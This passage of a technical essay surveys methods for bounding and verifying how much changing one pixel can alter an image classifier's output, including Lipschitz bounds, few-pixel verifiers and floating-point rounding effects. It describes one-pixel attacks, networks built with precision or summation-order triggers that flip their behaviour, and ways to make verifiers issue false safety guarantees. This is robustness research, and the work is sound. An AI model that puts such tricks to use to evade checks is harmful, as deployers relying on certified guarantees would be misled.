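These networks keep the effect of one pixel very small. If the logits have a joint Euclidean constant of 1, changing one colour value by one level changes no logit by more than 1/255, and no probability by more than half of that, or about 0.002. This holds for every image, including static. During training, some of these networks divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. Keeping that step when computing probabilities divides the probability bound by the temperature.

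An ordinary network gives no comparable guarantee. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 picture. It falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of almost 150. The constrained network plotted next to it loses its margin slowly, and its classification is guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.24.

Lai and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why constrained networks classify less accurately. A small Lipschitz constant limits how many different labellings of the training images a network can fit with a given margin, so the network cannot have large margins on all the images at once. Their loss function stops rewarding margins that are already large enough, which leaves more capacity for the difficult images. On ImageNet, this change alone raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%.

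Larger networks also do better, but the gains come slowly. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at distance 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% when Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. Adding layers stopped helping at about 64. Training remains practical because orthogonal matrices and shifts work in low-precision arithmetic. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet takes 17.8 minutes for the two-billion-parameter network and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet.

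Training data may be the tighter limit on certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, larger versions of LipNeXt classified more images correctly but certified fewer of them, until Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. At that rate, each further gain of ten points would take four times as many images.

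## The exact effect of changing a whole pixel

Changing a pixel changes the output by at most the steepest slope times the size of the pixel change. The effect equals this bound only if the slope stays at its maximum along the whole path, which is much more likely for a change of one grey level than for a change of 255 levels, from black to white.

The two-pixel network

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) − 2·ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂)

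shows both cases. Its steepest slope is 6, for pixel 1. If pixel 2 is white and pixel 1 rises from level 254 to level 255, the first unit is on throughout and the output rises by exactly 6/255. Now suppose that pixel 1 goes from black to white while pixel 2 stays white. The slope allows a change of 6, but the output only rises from 0 to 3. Over the first half of the path, 2x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 2, so both units are off and the output doesn't move. The slope is 6 only over the second half.

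No other image gives a larger change. When pixel 1 is black, the output is −2(1 − x₂), and when it is white, the output is 3x₂. The difference is 2 + x₂, which is at most 3.

Pixel 2 has a smaller maximum slope, 3, but turning it from black to white can also change the output by 3. This happens when pixel 1 is white, because the first unit then stays on throughout the change. The slope bound is therefore twice the largest actual change for pixel 1 and exact for pixel 2.

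For pixel 1, the largest effect grows in proportion to the change up to 127 levels, where it is 2.99, and stays at 3 from 128 levels on. Hatfield-Dodds presumably meant a curve like this by the "sensitivity curve" in the prize offer. Any point on the curve gives a bound for larger changes. For example, a change of 100 levels consists of 100 one-level steps, so its effect is at most 100 times the largest effect of a single step. A point doesn't give a bound for smaller changes, because an output that rises steeply and then falls back may be the same for black and white but change a lot between two neighbouring levels.

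Cutting the path into pieces also tightens the slope bound. When x₁ is below 1/2, 2x₁ + x₂ is below 2, so the first unit is off and the slope is at most 4. Above 1/2, the slope is at most 6. Each half of the path has length 1/2, so the total change is at most 2 + 3 = 5. Cutting the path into quarters and treating dark and bright values of pixel 2 separately lowers the bound to 4, and finer pieces bring it arbitrarily close to 3. But each additional pixel whose range we have to cut multiplies the number of pieces.

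### Trying every value for one image

For a single image, we can try every possible one-pixel change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each can take 255 other values, so there are 784 × 255 = 199,920 one-pixel variants. A computer that classifies 100,000 images per second can test them all in about two seconds. The result is exact for the program that ran, including its rounding errors.

Colour makes this much slower. A pixel with three colour values has 256³ − 1 other settings, or about 16.8 million, so a small image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 17 billion one-pixel variants. Checking them all at the same speed takes two days. If only one of the pixel's three colour values may change, there are 783,360 variants. Allowing more pixels to change also makes this much slower, because an MNIST image has about 20 billion variants in which two pixels change and about 2.6 × 10²⁴ in which five do.

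ReLU networks allow a shortcut because, when all pixels but one stay fixed, the output is a piecewise linear function of that pixel's value. Its highest and lowest values must occur at the ends of the range or at a kink, where some unit switches on or off. To find them, one can start at black, calculate where the first unit switches, jump to that point, and repeat until reaching white.

The network's output is 0 for the image (0.5, 0.6). As pixel 1 varies, units switch at x₁ = 0.2 and x₁ = 0.7, creating kinks in the output. The output is −0.8 at black, 0 at both kinks and 1.8 at white, so changing pixel 1 can move the output by at most 1.8. This limit also holds for pixel values between the stored levels. A colour pixel requires a search over three dimensions instead of one. Specially built deep networks can have an enormous number of kinks along a single line, but we can expect far fewer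 in most trained networks.

Over all images, neither method is feasible. There are roughly 10¹⁸⁹³ pairs of MNIST images that differ in one pixel.

### One-pixel attacks

An attacker needs only one harmful change and can search for it without trying every variant. Su, Vargas and Sakurai did this in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017). They described each change by five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour, and searched with differential evolution, which improves a set of candidates by combining them into new ones. The search uses the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients.

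"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" found that changing one pixel could move about 68% of the CIFAR-10 test images tried, and 16% of the ImageNet images, to at least one wrong class. These figures are lower bounds on the share of vulnerable images, because the search may miss a change that works. They are for classifiers of that time with no special defence.

Newer work gives exact counts for some small networks. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) covers the first 100 test images for each of eight classifiers. For every image that the network classified correctly, it lists whether any change to a single pixel could alter the class. These results were computed with Calzone, an exact verifier from 2023. "Hardened" networks were trained with adversarial examples. Fashion-MNIST contains grey pictures of clothing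 in the same format as MNIST.

| Data | Network | Correct | No single pixel alters the class | Proved by linear bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dense, hardened | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional, hardened | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | Medium convolutional, hardened | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | Large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
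| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional, hardened | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Medium convolutional, hardened | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, hardened | 70 | 61 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, changing one pixel could alter the class of 9 of the 70 images, or 13%. That is far below 68%, but the networks differ in size and training, so the difference doesn't measure progress in defences. On MNIST, between one and five images per network were vulnerable.

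### Why a box is too coarse

The last column of the table shows how many images the paper's own fast method could prove safe. The method fails on some images, but it improves a great deal on the usual approach.

Most verifiers work on a box, a set of images in which each pixel has its own range and all pixels may vary at once. Across the one-pixel variants of an image, each pixel takes every value from 0 to 1, so the smallest box that contains all the variants contains every possible image. Unless the classifier puts every image in the same class, no verifier can succeed on this box.

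Many verifiers use linear bound propagation, which bounds each unit's value between two linear functions of the pixels, then finds the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compute both over exactly the images that differ from the original in at most t pixels. For the minimum, they calculate how much each pixel alone could decrease the lower function, then subtract the t largest decreases from the function's value at the original image. For the maximum, they add the t largest possible increases to the upper function's value there. Over a box, one must add the contributions of all the pixels.

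They illustrate this with the function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃, whose inputs run from −1 to 1. At the image (−0.3, 0, 0.65) its value is 3.95. Changing x₁ alone can lower this value by at most 1.4, changing x₂ alone by at most 3, and changing x₃ alone by at most 11.55.

| Allowed change | Lowest value |
|---|---|
| One input | 3.95 − 11.55 = −7.6 |
| Two inputs | 3.95 − 11.55 − 3 = −10.6 |
| All three inputs (the box) | 3.95 − 11.55 − 3 − 1.4 = −12 |

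In their small example network, where two inputs may change, the better ranges prove that the output is at least 0.05, while the box only proves that it is at least −1. The gain is much larger for real images. Changing one pixel can change the average of 784 pixels by at most 1/784, but over the box the average can be anything from 0 to 1.

No convex set that contains all the few-pixel variants can give a better range for a linear function. The smallest such set is the part of the box that also lies within a stretched version of the ℓ1 ball. Both conditions are necessary when more than one pixel may change. In high dimensions, the stretched ball alone has almost the same volume as the smallest set, but it lets a single input use the whole budget and go outside its allowed range. In the example with two changes, the lowest value would be 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, a worse bound than the box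 alone gives. If only one pixel may change, the stretched ball lies entirely within the box, so it is the same as the smallest set.

The method proved nothing for four of the eight networks, even with exact ranges for linear functions. It still has to approximate the ReLUs, and those approximations must hold for every possible changed pixel. For example, changing one pixel may switch on a unit that takes its input from the top left of the image, and changing another may switch on a unit that takes its input from the bottom right. No single-pixel change does both, but the final bound includes the approximation errors of both units.

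### Verifying groups of pixels

If only one pixel may change, a verifier can avoid this problem by checking each of the 784 pixels separately. With five pixels, there are about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels to check, so verifiers have to cover many sets at once.

Calzone does this with covering designs, which are collections of pixel groups chosen so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one group. For example, the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. Calzone lets all pixels in a group vary freely and runs an ordinary box verifier. If the verifier finds no proof, Calzone covers the group with smaller ones and tries again. For groups of exactly t pixels, it uses a mixed-integer program, which gives an exact answer. Its successor CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), can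 handle more changed pixels. It starts with groups of different sizes, which it chooses by predicting how long the whole proof will take.

Both verifiers overestimate what an attacker can do within a group, because they let every pixel in the group change when the attacker can change only t of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen put their exact ranges into CoVerD, which lets larger groups pass the check, so fewer groups are needed. They tested the new version on CoVerD's hardest problems, with three to six changed pixels, eight graphics processors and a limit of five hours per image. For robust images, it was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as the original, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on problems that both versions finished within minutes.

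*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) no longer requires one group to contain all the changed pixels. For instance, its verifier can fix one pixel as changed and let any four others change anywhere in the image. This gives only 784 cases, one for each pixel. Proving one case covers every set of five pixels that includes the fixed one, more than 15 billion sets in all. If a proof fails, the verifier fixes a second pixel and tries again, fixing more pixels as needed. It first samples different kinds of cases to predict which starting point will be quickest.

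For five changed pixels, the comparison with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's version of CoVerD is clear:

| Networks | FocusBranch | CoVerD with exact ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 87.2% verified, 75 seconds on average | 42.5% verified |
| Convolutional | 85.9% verified, 151 seconds on average | 61.4% verified |

All these verifiers prove that a given image's class stays the same. They don't report how far the probabilities move, although one could use the same linear bounds for that.

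### Two copies of the network

To find the largest change over all images, one can let an optimisation program choose the image as well. The program contains two copies of the network, one for the image x before the change and one for the image x′ after it. For a change of up to t in pixel j, it solves

maximise f(x′) − f(x)

subject to |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ t, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every other pixel i

with all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because the two images can swap places, this also covers decreases. Solving the problem for each of the 784 pixels gives the exact maximum for one logit.

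In the two-pixel example with t = 1, the solver would choose x = (0, 1) and x′ = (1, 1), which gives 3. With t = 1/255, it would find 6/255. LipMIP maximises the slope instead, so it finds 6 in both cases and doesn't account for the flat part of the longer path.

Each ReLU needs two on/off variables, one for each copy of the network, whereas LipMIP uses one per ReLU. The worst-case running time is exponential in the number of these variables. One could also require every pixel to be a whole number of levels, which would exclude images that a file can't store.

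The size of the region matters even more. Near one given image, a verifier that uses a single copy of the network can be exact for very large networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports exact results for networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Two-copy programs that cover all images are limited to much smaller networks.

### Tracking the differences between the copies

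In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) measured how soon exact solutions become impossible. They compared two exact methods with their own faster bound on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. One of the exact methods was Reluplex, a 2017 solver whose developers first proposed the two-copy approach.

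| Hidden units | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | Faster bound | Excess over the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 13% |
| 12 | 130 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 37% |
| 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 seconds | 1 second | 32% |
| 32 | over 24 hours | 74 seconds | 5 seconds | 40% |
| 64 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 50 seconds | unknown |

The faster bound relies on extra variables for the difference between the two copies at every unit. Let d and e be the differences in a ReLU's input and output, as for LipSDP. If d is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, two linear inequalities enclose all the possibilities:

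l·(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ e ≤ u·(d − l)/(u − l)

They don't need on/off variables. The method also splits the network into short overlapping pieces and computes the possible values and differences layer by layer.

Without the difference variables, such shortcuts give bounds that are far too loose. If we know only that a unit lies between 0 and 1.5 in each copy, we have to allow for it being 0 in one and 1.5 in the other, even when the two images are almost the same. In Wang and colleagues' example with two inputs, the output can differ by at most 0.2. Cutting the network into pieces gives a bound of 1.5 without the difference variables and 0.3 with them.

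For a one-level change to pixel 1 of our two-pixel network, the linear inequalities alone give 10/255, the same as multiplying the absolute weights, because they allow both units to respond to the same change. To reduce this error, Wang and colleagues keep exact on/off variables for the units where the linear inequalities are least accurate. In our example, keeping them for both units gives the exact value, 6/255.

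They also computed upper bounds on how much the outputs of three convolutional MNIST networks can change when every pixel may change by up to two levels. The largest network had 5,824 hidden units, and each network took 3.3 to 4.8 hours. For the two of ten outputs they list per network, the upper bounds were 1.7 to 2.9 times the largest change that an attack on the dataset's images found.

These bounds also cover the special case where only one pixel changes by one level. For the smallest of the three networks, with 1,416 units, both listed bounds were below 0.58. If these outputs are logits and the other eight behave similarly, no single one-level change can move a probability by more than about 0.29 for any image. Apart from rounding, that would be an informative answer to the prize question for this network, though not for an EfficientNet. A program written for one changed pixel could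 probably prove much tighter bounds.

### Units that both copies share

Changing a single pixel has an advantage over changing all pixels slightly because many units in a convolutional network don't depend on that pixel and so have the same value in both copies. With 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of 1, one MNIST pixel affects at most 9 of the 784 positions in the first layer and 25 in the second. At all other positions, the two copies can share a single on/off variable for each unit.

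Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use this in a verifier called VHAGaR. VHAGaR is designed to find a slightly different quantity, the margin an image needs for no allowed change to alter its class. The required margin can be smaller than the largest possible drop in margin because, for example, a drop of 10 doesn't alter the class of an image with a margin of 20.

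One of their tests allowed any change to a 3 × 3 block near the centre of the image, including any change to just one of its nine pixels. The table gives the bounds on the required margin as a percentage of the largest margin the network can produce, averaged over pairs of classes.

| Data | Units | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 550 | 13% | 13% | 0.8 minutes |
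| MNIST | 2,077 | 13% | 13% | 3 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 550 | 11% | 11% | 9 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 664 | 14% | 22% | 51 minutes |

Most of this speed comes from sharing. For the MNIST network with 550 units, a plain two-copy program still had bounds of 13% and 34% after three hours. Adding the shared variables and similar links between the copies made the bounds meet in 0.9 minutes. When every pixel could change by up to 0.05, much less sharing was possible, and VHAGaR's bounds were still 23% and 44% after three hours.

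In the same test, sampling again underestimated the required margin. Applying the block changes to 70,000 images from the dataset gave only 6%, less than half the true value. However, the worst cases may be images of static, which VHAGaR covers but which aren't in the dataset.

### Newer methods for pairs of inputs

Two tools from 2026 extend difference tracking. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) write the values in both copies, and the difference between them, as linear formulas in the same variables, so the parts that the copies share cancel. If the result is too loose, their tool, TwoSafe, halves the range of one variable and treats each half separately.

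TwoSafe handled a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor readings. In 1.4 seconds, it proved that changing every reading by up to 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1, never alters a classification made with a probability above 60%. An earlier tool for the same property had handled only 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe took longer on a smaller network for aircraft collision avoidance, which had 300 ReLUs in six layers. It needed almost two hours at a threshold of 70% and ran out of time at 60%. The activity network was probably easier because its training had penalised large weights. None of the tests used images.

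Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers with up to 9,518 units, but only on pairs of images close to a given one. Their tool, SABRE, uses branch and bound, but splits a problem by whether a unit's input is larger in one copy of the network or the other, rather than by whether the unit is on or off. Knowing which input is larger tightens the linear inequalities, but they remain approximations, so SABRE can fail to prove a true statement however long it runs.

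On four of five benchmarks, SABRE solved more problems than splitting by on and off. On the fifth, CIFAR-10, it solved 23 problems, while the best alternative solved 31. SABRE's advantage may be small for a one-pixel change, because the direction of the pixel's change already determines the sign of every difference in the first layer.

Their results confirm that problems get easier when fewer inputs change. SABRE solved 24 of 45 test problems when all inputs could change and 41 when only an eighth could. The average number of units that could switch, out of 2,068, fell from 406 to 17.

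EfficientNets benefit less from this. Their first squeeze-and-excitation layer averages each channel over the whole image, so one changed pixel can then affect every position, and the copies share nothing after the first few layers. A mixed-integer program with linear constraints also cannot represent Swish or the multiplying gates exactly. One would have to enclose them between linear pieces, which gives only an upper bound on a pixel's effect.

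## What computer arithmetic does to the bounds

The bounds so far hold for networks that compute with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but a proof that ignores them is about a slightly different function from the one the computer runs.

### Rounding, underflow and overflow

Most image classifiers use the float32 format, which stores 24 significant binary digits and a power of two. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.0000001, but between 2²³ (8,388,608) and 2²⁴ it is 1. The computer rounds each result to the nearest available number, so for results of ordinary size

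computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ 2⁻²⁴

This rule fails for very large and very small results. A result of 2¹²⁸ or more overflows and becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, "not a number". The subnormal numbers, which lie below 2⁻¹²⁶, have fewer digits and are all multiples of 2⁻¹⁴⁹. A result too small even for these underflows, or rounds to 0.

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Float32 rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, so adding from left to right gives 0. Adding the 1 last gives 1, as does using the 64-bit format, float64. In practice, the order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images the computer processes at once.

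### A proven bound that fails

This network has one pixel and one ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 8,388,608) − 8,388,608

In real arithmetic, f(x) = x for every pixel value. Both weights are 1, so the product bound is 1, and a change of one grey level moves the output by 1/255, about 0.004. In float32, however, the addition rounds x to a whole number. Level 127 (0.498) becomes 0 and level 128 (0.502) becomes 1, so going from one to the other moves the output by 1, which is 255 times the proven bound.

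A somewhat larger Lipschitz constant would not help because, as Murray points out, rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Here the output jumps by 1 between the input 0.5 and the next float32 number, which is 2⁻²⁴ larger.

Trained networks show the same effect on a much smaller scale. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed a single pixel value by up to a millionth and plotted the change in the logits. The logit change fluctuated irregularly instead of growing in proportion to the pixel change. No ReLU had switched on or off, so the fluctuations came from rounding alone.

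### A network with zero sensitivity

The prize question allowed entrants to choose the weights, and Maxwell, a commenter in the thread, proposed using underflow to hide the last bit from the network. The proposal assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that each value entering the network comes from exactly one original pixel. It works as follows:

1. The first convolution has a weight of 2⁻¹⁴⁹ at the centre of its kernel and 0 elsewhere. A pixel at level k gives k/255 × 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which rounds to 0 for levels up to 127 and to 2⁻¹⁴⁹ for higher ones.
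2. Batch normalisation divides by 2⁻⁴⁹ and multiplies by 2¹⁰⁰, which turns 2⁻¹⁴⁹ into 1 and leaves 0 unchanged.
3. The remaining layers classify the resulting black-and-white picture.

Flipping the last bit never changes 127 to 128 or 128 to 127, so the first layer's output stays the same, and so does everything computed from it. The largest possible change in any probability is therefore exactly 0, whatever weights the later layers have.

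Maxwell checked the threshold with the Python library numpy, but a full network would raise two more problems. Batch normalisation divides by at least 0.003 when its added constant ε is 0.00001, which is far above 2⁻⁴⁹, and a network with ε set to 0 might not count as a standard EfficientNet. Some software may also combine the division and the multiplication into a single factor beforehand, and that factor would be 2¹⁴⁹, which overflows. Both problems seem fixable, because batch normalisation can multiply by 2¹²⁷ in total and the next layer's weights can supply the remaining factor.

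Only one colour channel should have a nonzero weight. If all three have the weight 2⁻¹⁴⁹ and the hardware adds their products before rounding, the thresholds fall at levels 42.5, 127.5 and 212.5, and a last-bit flip can cross the first and the last. Enlarging the digit by blending neighbouring pixels would also break the argument, because an equal blend of levels 127 and 128 lies exactly on the threshold at 127.5, and raising 128 to 129 pushes the blend over it.

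Some systems replace subnormal numbers with 0 to save time, which is a more serious problem. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and offers no supported way to turn it off. The weight 2⁻¹⁴⁹ then becomes 0, so the network gives every image the same answer it would give a black one. The sensitivity is still zero, but the network classifies only about one digit in ten correctly.

The rounding in the one-pixel example could set the same threshold without subnormal numbers. Batch normalisation would add 8,388,608 through its stored mean, then subtract it through β. This fails if the software combines the two shifts in advance, because they then cancel before any rounding.

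The required 99% accuracy is plausible, since handwritten digits remain legible in black and white, but Maxwell only predicted it. Hatfield-Dodds called the assumptions fair and offered to pay if the idea worked. Maxwell promised to build the network when time allowed and send the code. There is no record of a finished network or a payment in the thread or in Maxwell's three LessWrong comments. The two may have settled the matter privately.

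Hatfield-Dodds also replied that the trick is very unlike the safety proofs people care about and gives no way to reason about nonzero sensitivity. This seems right, because most one-level changes have no effect only because the construction concentrates all the classifier's sensitivity in the step from 127 to 128. That step now has the same effect as turning the pixel from black to white, which is as hard to bound as it was before.

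Maxwell's second idea would make the answer 1 instead of 0. In real arithmetic, softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but in float32 it gives both once one logit exceeds all the others by more than about 104. One could train a network to give one class probability 1 on a fixed random image, and another class probability 1 on the same image with one bit flipped. Computing both outputs would be the obvious proof, but the rules forbid running the network.

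### Verifiers misled by rounding

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming that is exact in theory. They dimmed an image to the point where the verifier still declared it safe, but dimming it by another ten-millionth would have changed the verdict. The worst allowed change then left almost no margin, so they added tiny random changes until rounding caused the network to classify the image differently.

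They tried the attack on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, was the most vulnerable, with the attack succeeding on half of the images.

CROWN, a faster verifier with looser bounds, did not certify any of the dimmed MNIST images as safe. Its loose bounds prevented false guarantees on these images, but it did give one for a network that Jia and Rinard had designed to exploit rounding.

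Lipschitz bounds are also loose, but their slack does not always absorb rounding errors. Murray tested the certifier by Tobler and colleagues on three image classifiers trained to have small product bounds. It gave false guarantees for all three, but only for changes of Euclidean length 0.000002 or less, about a two-thousandth of a grey level. With 16-bit arithmetic, it gave false guarantees for changes of length up to 0.009, more than two grey levels.

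Murray searched for false guarantees at the distances normally used for these classifiers and found none for any test image when the changed image also had to consist of whole grey levels. The search could have missed some, but rounding seems to matter little for ordinary float32 networks.

Computer arithmetic matters much more if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer, much as in the one-pixel example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the Lipschitz bounds, which ignore biases, did not change. For 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, the certifier still guaranteed that no change of length up to 0.3 would alter the class, but Murray found a change that did for 24 of them. Similar networks for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 had at least 204 and 370 false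 guarantees, respectively.

Rounding also affects the certifier's own calculations. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports input changes that are smaller than the computed safe distance but still change the predicted class. This happens even with linear classifiers, which have an exact formula for the safe distance.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently on different computers. A hidden unit computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the result determines whether the network gives its normal answers or wrong ones. One of these networks classified 98.11% of MNIST images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's output depended on the order of summation. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, it scored 0.11% when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten.

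Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and none detected the precision trigger or the hardest of three order triggers. However, that order trigger did not fire in any of the eight set-ups in which they ran the network.

### Rounding outwards

If a program using interval arithmetic always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, each interval contains the exact result. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* recommends this rounding for a certifier's own calculations.

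But the interval may not contain the deployed network's output. Szász and colleagues prove that it does if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the network, but it can miss the output if the order differs. Their hardest example adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, and then subtracts 2²⁴. If the verifier works in that order, every step is exact, so its interval contains only 512. But if the network starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result after subtracting 2²⁴ is 0.

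Outward rounding can also make the bounds much looser. Murray tested the verifier GPUPoly on five image classifiers, with all its calculations in 32-bit arithmetic. On the MNIST classifier, it proved 90% of the images correctly classified and safe, compared with 97% when rounding was ignored. On the other four, it proved almost none.

### Adding an error term

One can instead keep the real-number bound and add a limit on the rounding error. If E(x) is the most by which the computed output for image x can differ from the exact one, then for any two images

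|computed f(x) − computed f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ + E(x) + E(y)

In the one-pixel example, each output is off by at most 0.5. The bound for one grey level is therefore 1/255 + 0.5 + 0.5, or about 1.004, and the actual change is 1.

Murray calculates such limits for dense ReLU networks, starting from a standard result about sums of n products. Apart from a tiny allowance for underflow, the error is at most

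((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × the sum of the products' absolute values

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in float32. For 784 pixels the first factor is about 0.00005. The limit holds for every order of summation. In the example with 512 ones it is about 1,028, more than enough to cover both 512 and 0.

Each layer multiplies the error from the previous layer by roughly its own spectral norm and adds a new error, which grows with the size of the numbers it receives. Murray therefore also bounds the size of these numbers, and the same calculation shows whether any of them could overflow. The final check requires the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz bound plus two error terms, one for the given image and one for the worst image within the allowed distance. The calculation could cover every MNIST image at once by starting from 28, the greatest possible length of such an image.

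The table shows the share of test images for which Murray could guarantee that no change within the stated Euclidean distance alters the class. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network on each image in 64-bit arithmetic and tightens the limits using the measured error and the measured size of the numbers.

| Data | Distance | Rounding ignored | Error terms added | Error terms and 64-bit run |
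|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The method rejected every false guarantee Murray found. It lost few guarantees on the first two datasets but more than half on CIFAR-10, or about 29% in the 64-bit run. CIFAR-10 images contain many more numbers, so their rounding errors are larger relative to the small change that the guarantee covers. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the same architecture lost only about one percentage point on a set of handwritten characters. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method could not guarantee anything for any network.

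The theory assumes that computing the activation function adds no rounding error, which is true of ReLU but not of swish. Murray expects activations like swish, separate batch normalisation and skip connections to each need one more error term. EfficientNets have all three, as well as squeeze-and-excitation layers.

Jia and Rinard suggest another remedy, restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps so that rounding errors can be removed entirely. The exact results then lie on a grid, and if the grid spacing is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each computed result to the nearest grid point recovers the exact one. The order of summation no longer affects the result, but the network has to be designed and trained with this restriction.

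### Certifiers with machine-checked proofs

A program that applies a correct theorem can still give false guarantees if it has a bug. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. One was the rescaling error that made its norms far too small. To avoid dividing by zero when rescaling a vector to length 1, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. This barely affects a vector of length 1, but a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰ ends up with a length of about 0.09 instead of 1.

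The second fault was that the program skipped any class with the same logit as the top class, when it was meant to compare the top class with all the others. When all the logits were equal, it made no comparisons and marked the image as safe at any distance. Tobler and colleagues found inputs that trigger this fault for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The third fault came from floating-point arithmetic. For a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and again marked everything as safe.

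They proved their own certifier correct in Dafny from a few standard facts of linear algebra. It is slow because it calculates with exact fractions. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, although each image then took only about 8 milliseconds. The proof also assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic, which is why Murray could find false guarantees.

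Murray's 64-bit version of Gram iteration takes only 5.5 seconds for the MNIST network and 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. Checking an image takes 2 to 6 milliseconds without the extra 64-bit run. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, including the treatment of rounding, but not the Python program that applies it.

Verifiers based on search are much more complicated, so their results are easier to check than their code. The verifier Marabou can output a proof with its answer, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents Imarabou, a small program that checks such proofs. It relies on the Farkas lemma, which states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, they can be combined into an obvious contradiction. For example, adding x ≥ 2 and −x ≥ −1 gives 0 ≥ 1. Finding the right combination may take a long search,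 but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. An earlier version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), already used exact numbers and was slower than the unverified C++ checker.

*TorchLean* (2026) applies the same idea to CROWN. Other programs can compute the bounds, and the proof assistant Lean checks them. TorchLean also includes a model of float32 that reproduces the arithmetic bit for bit, and separate models for proving limits on rounding errors. A proof about the float32 model applies to a deployed network only if the hardware rounds the same way and adds in the same order.

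## When a loose bound is enough

A bound on a pixel's effect can be far above the true value and still prove a property, as long as the bound is smaller than the slack, the largest change under which the property still holds. If the predicted class must stay the same, the slack is the margin, which is the top class's logit minus the runner-up's. If no probability may move by more than 0.05, the slack is 0.05.

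A Lipschitz bound computed from the weights alone can prove that the probabilities stay within a given tolerance for every image. Proving that the predicted class stays the same requires a separate check for each image, because any useful classifier has images on the border between two classes, where the margin is zero and a tiny change can alter the class. For this check, one computes the Lipschitz bound once, runs the network on each image, and compares the margin with the largest change the bound allows. The prize rules forbade running the model, so an entrant could only use the proof for probabilities.

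### The margin test

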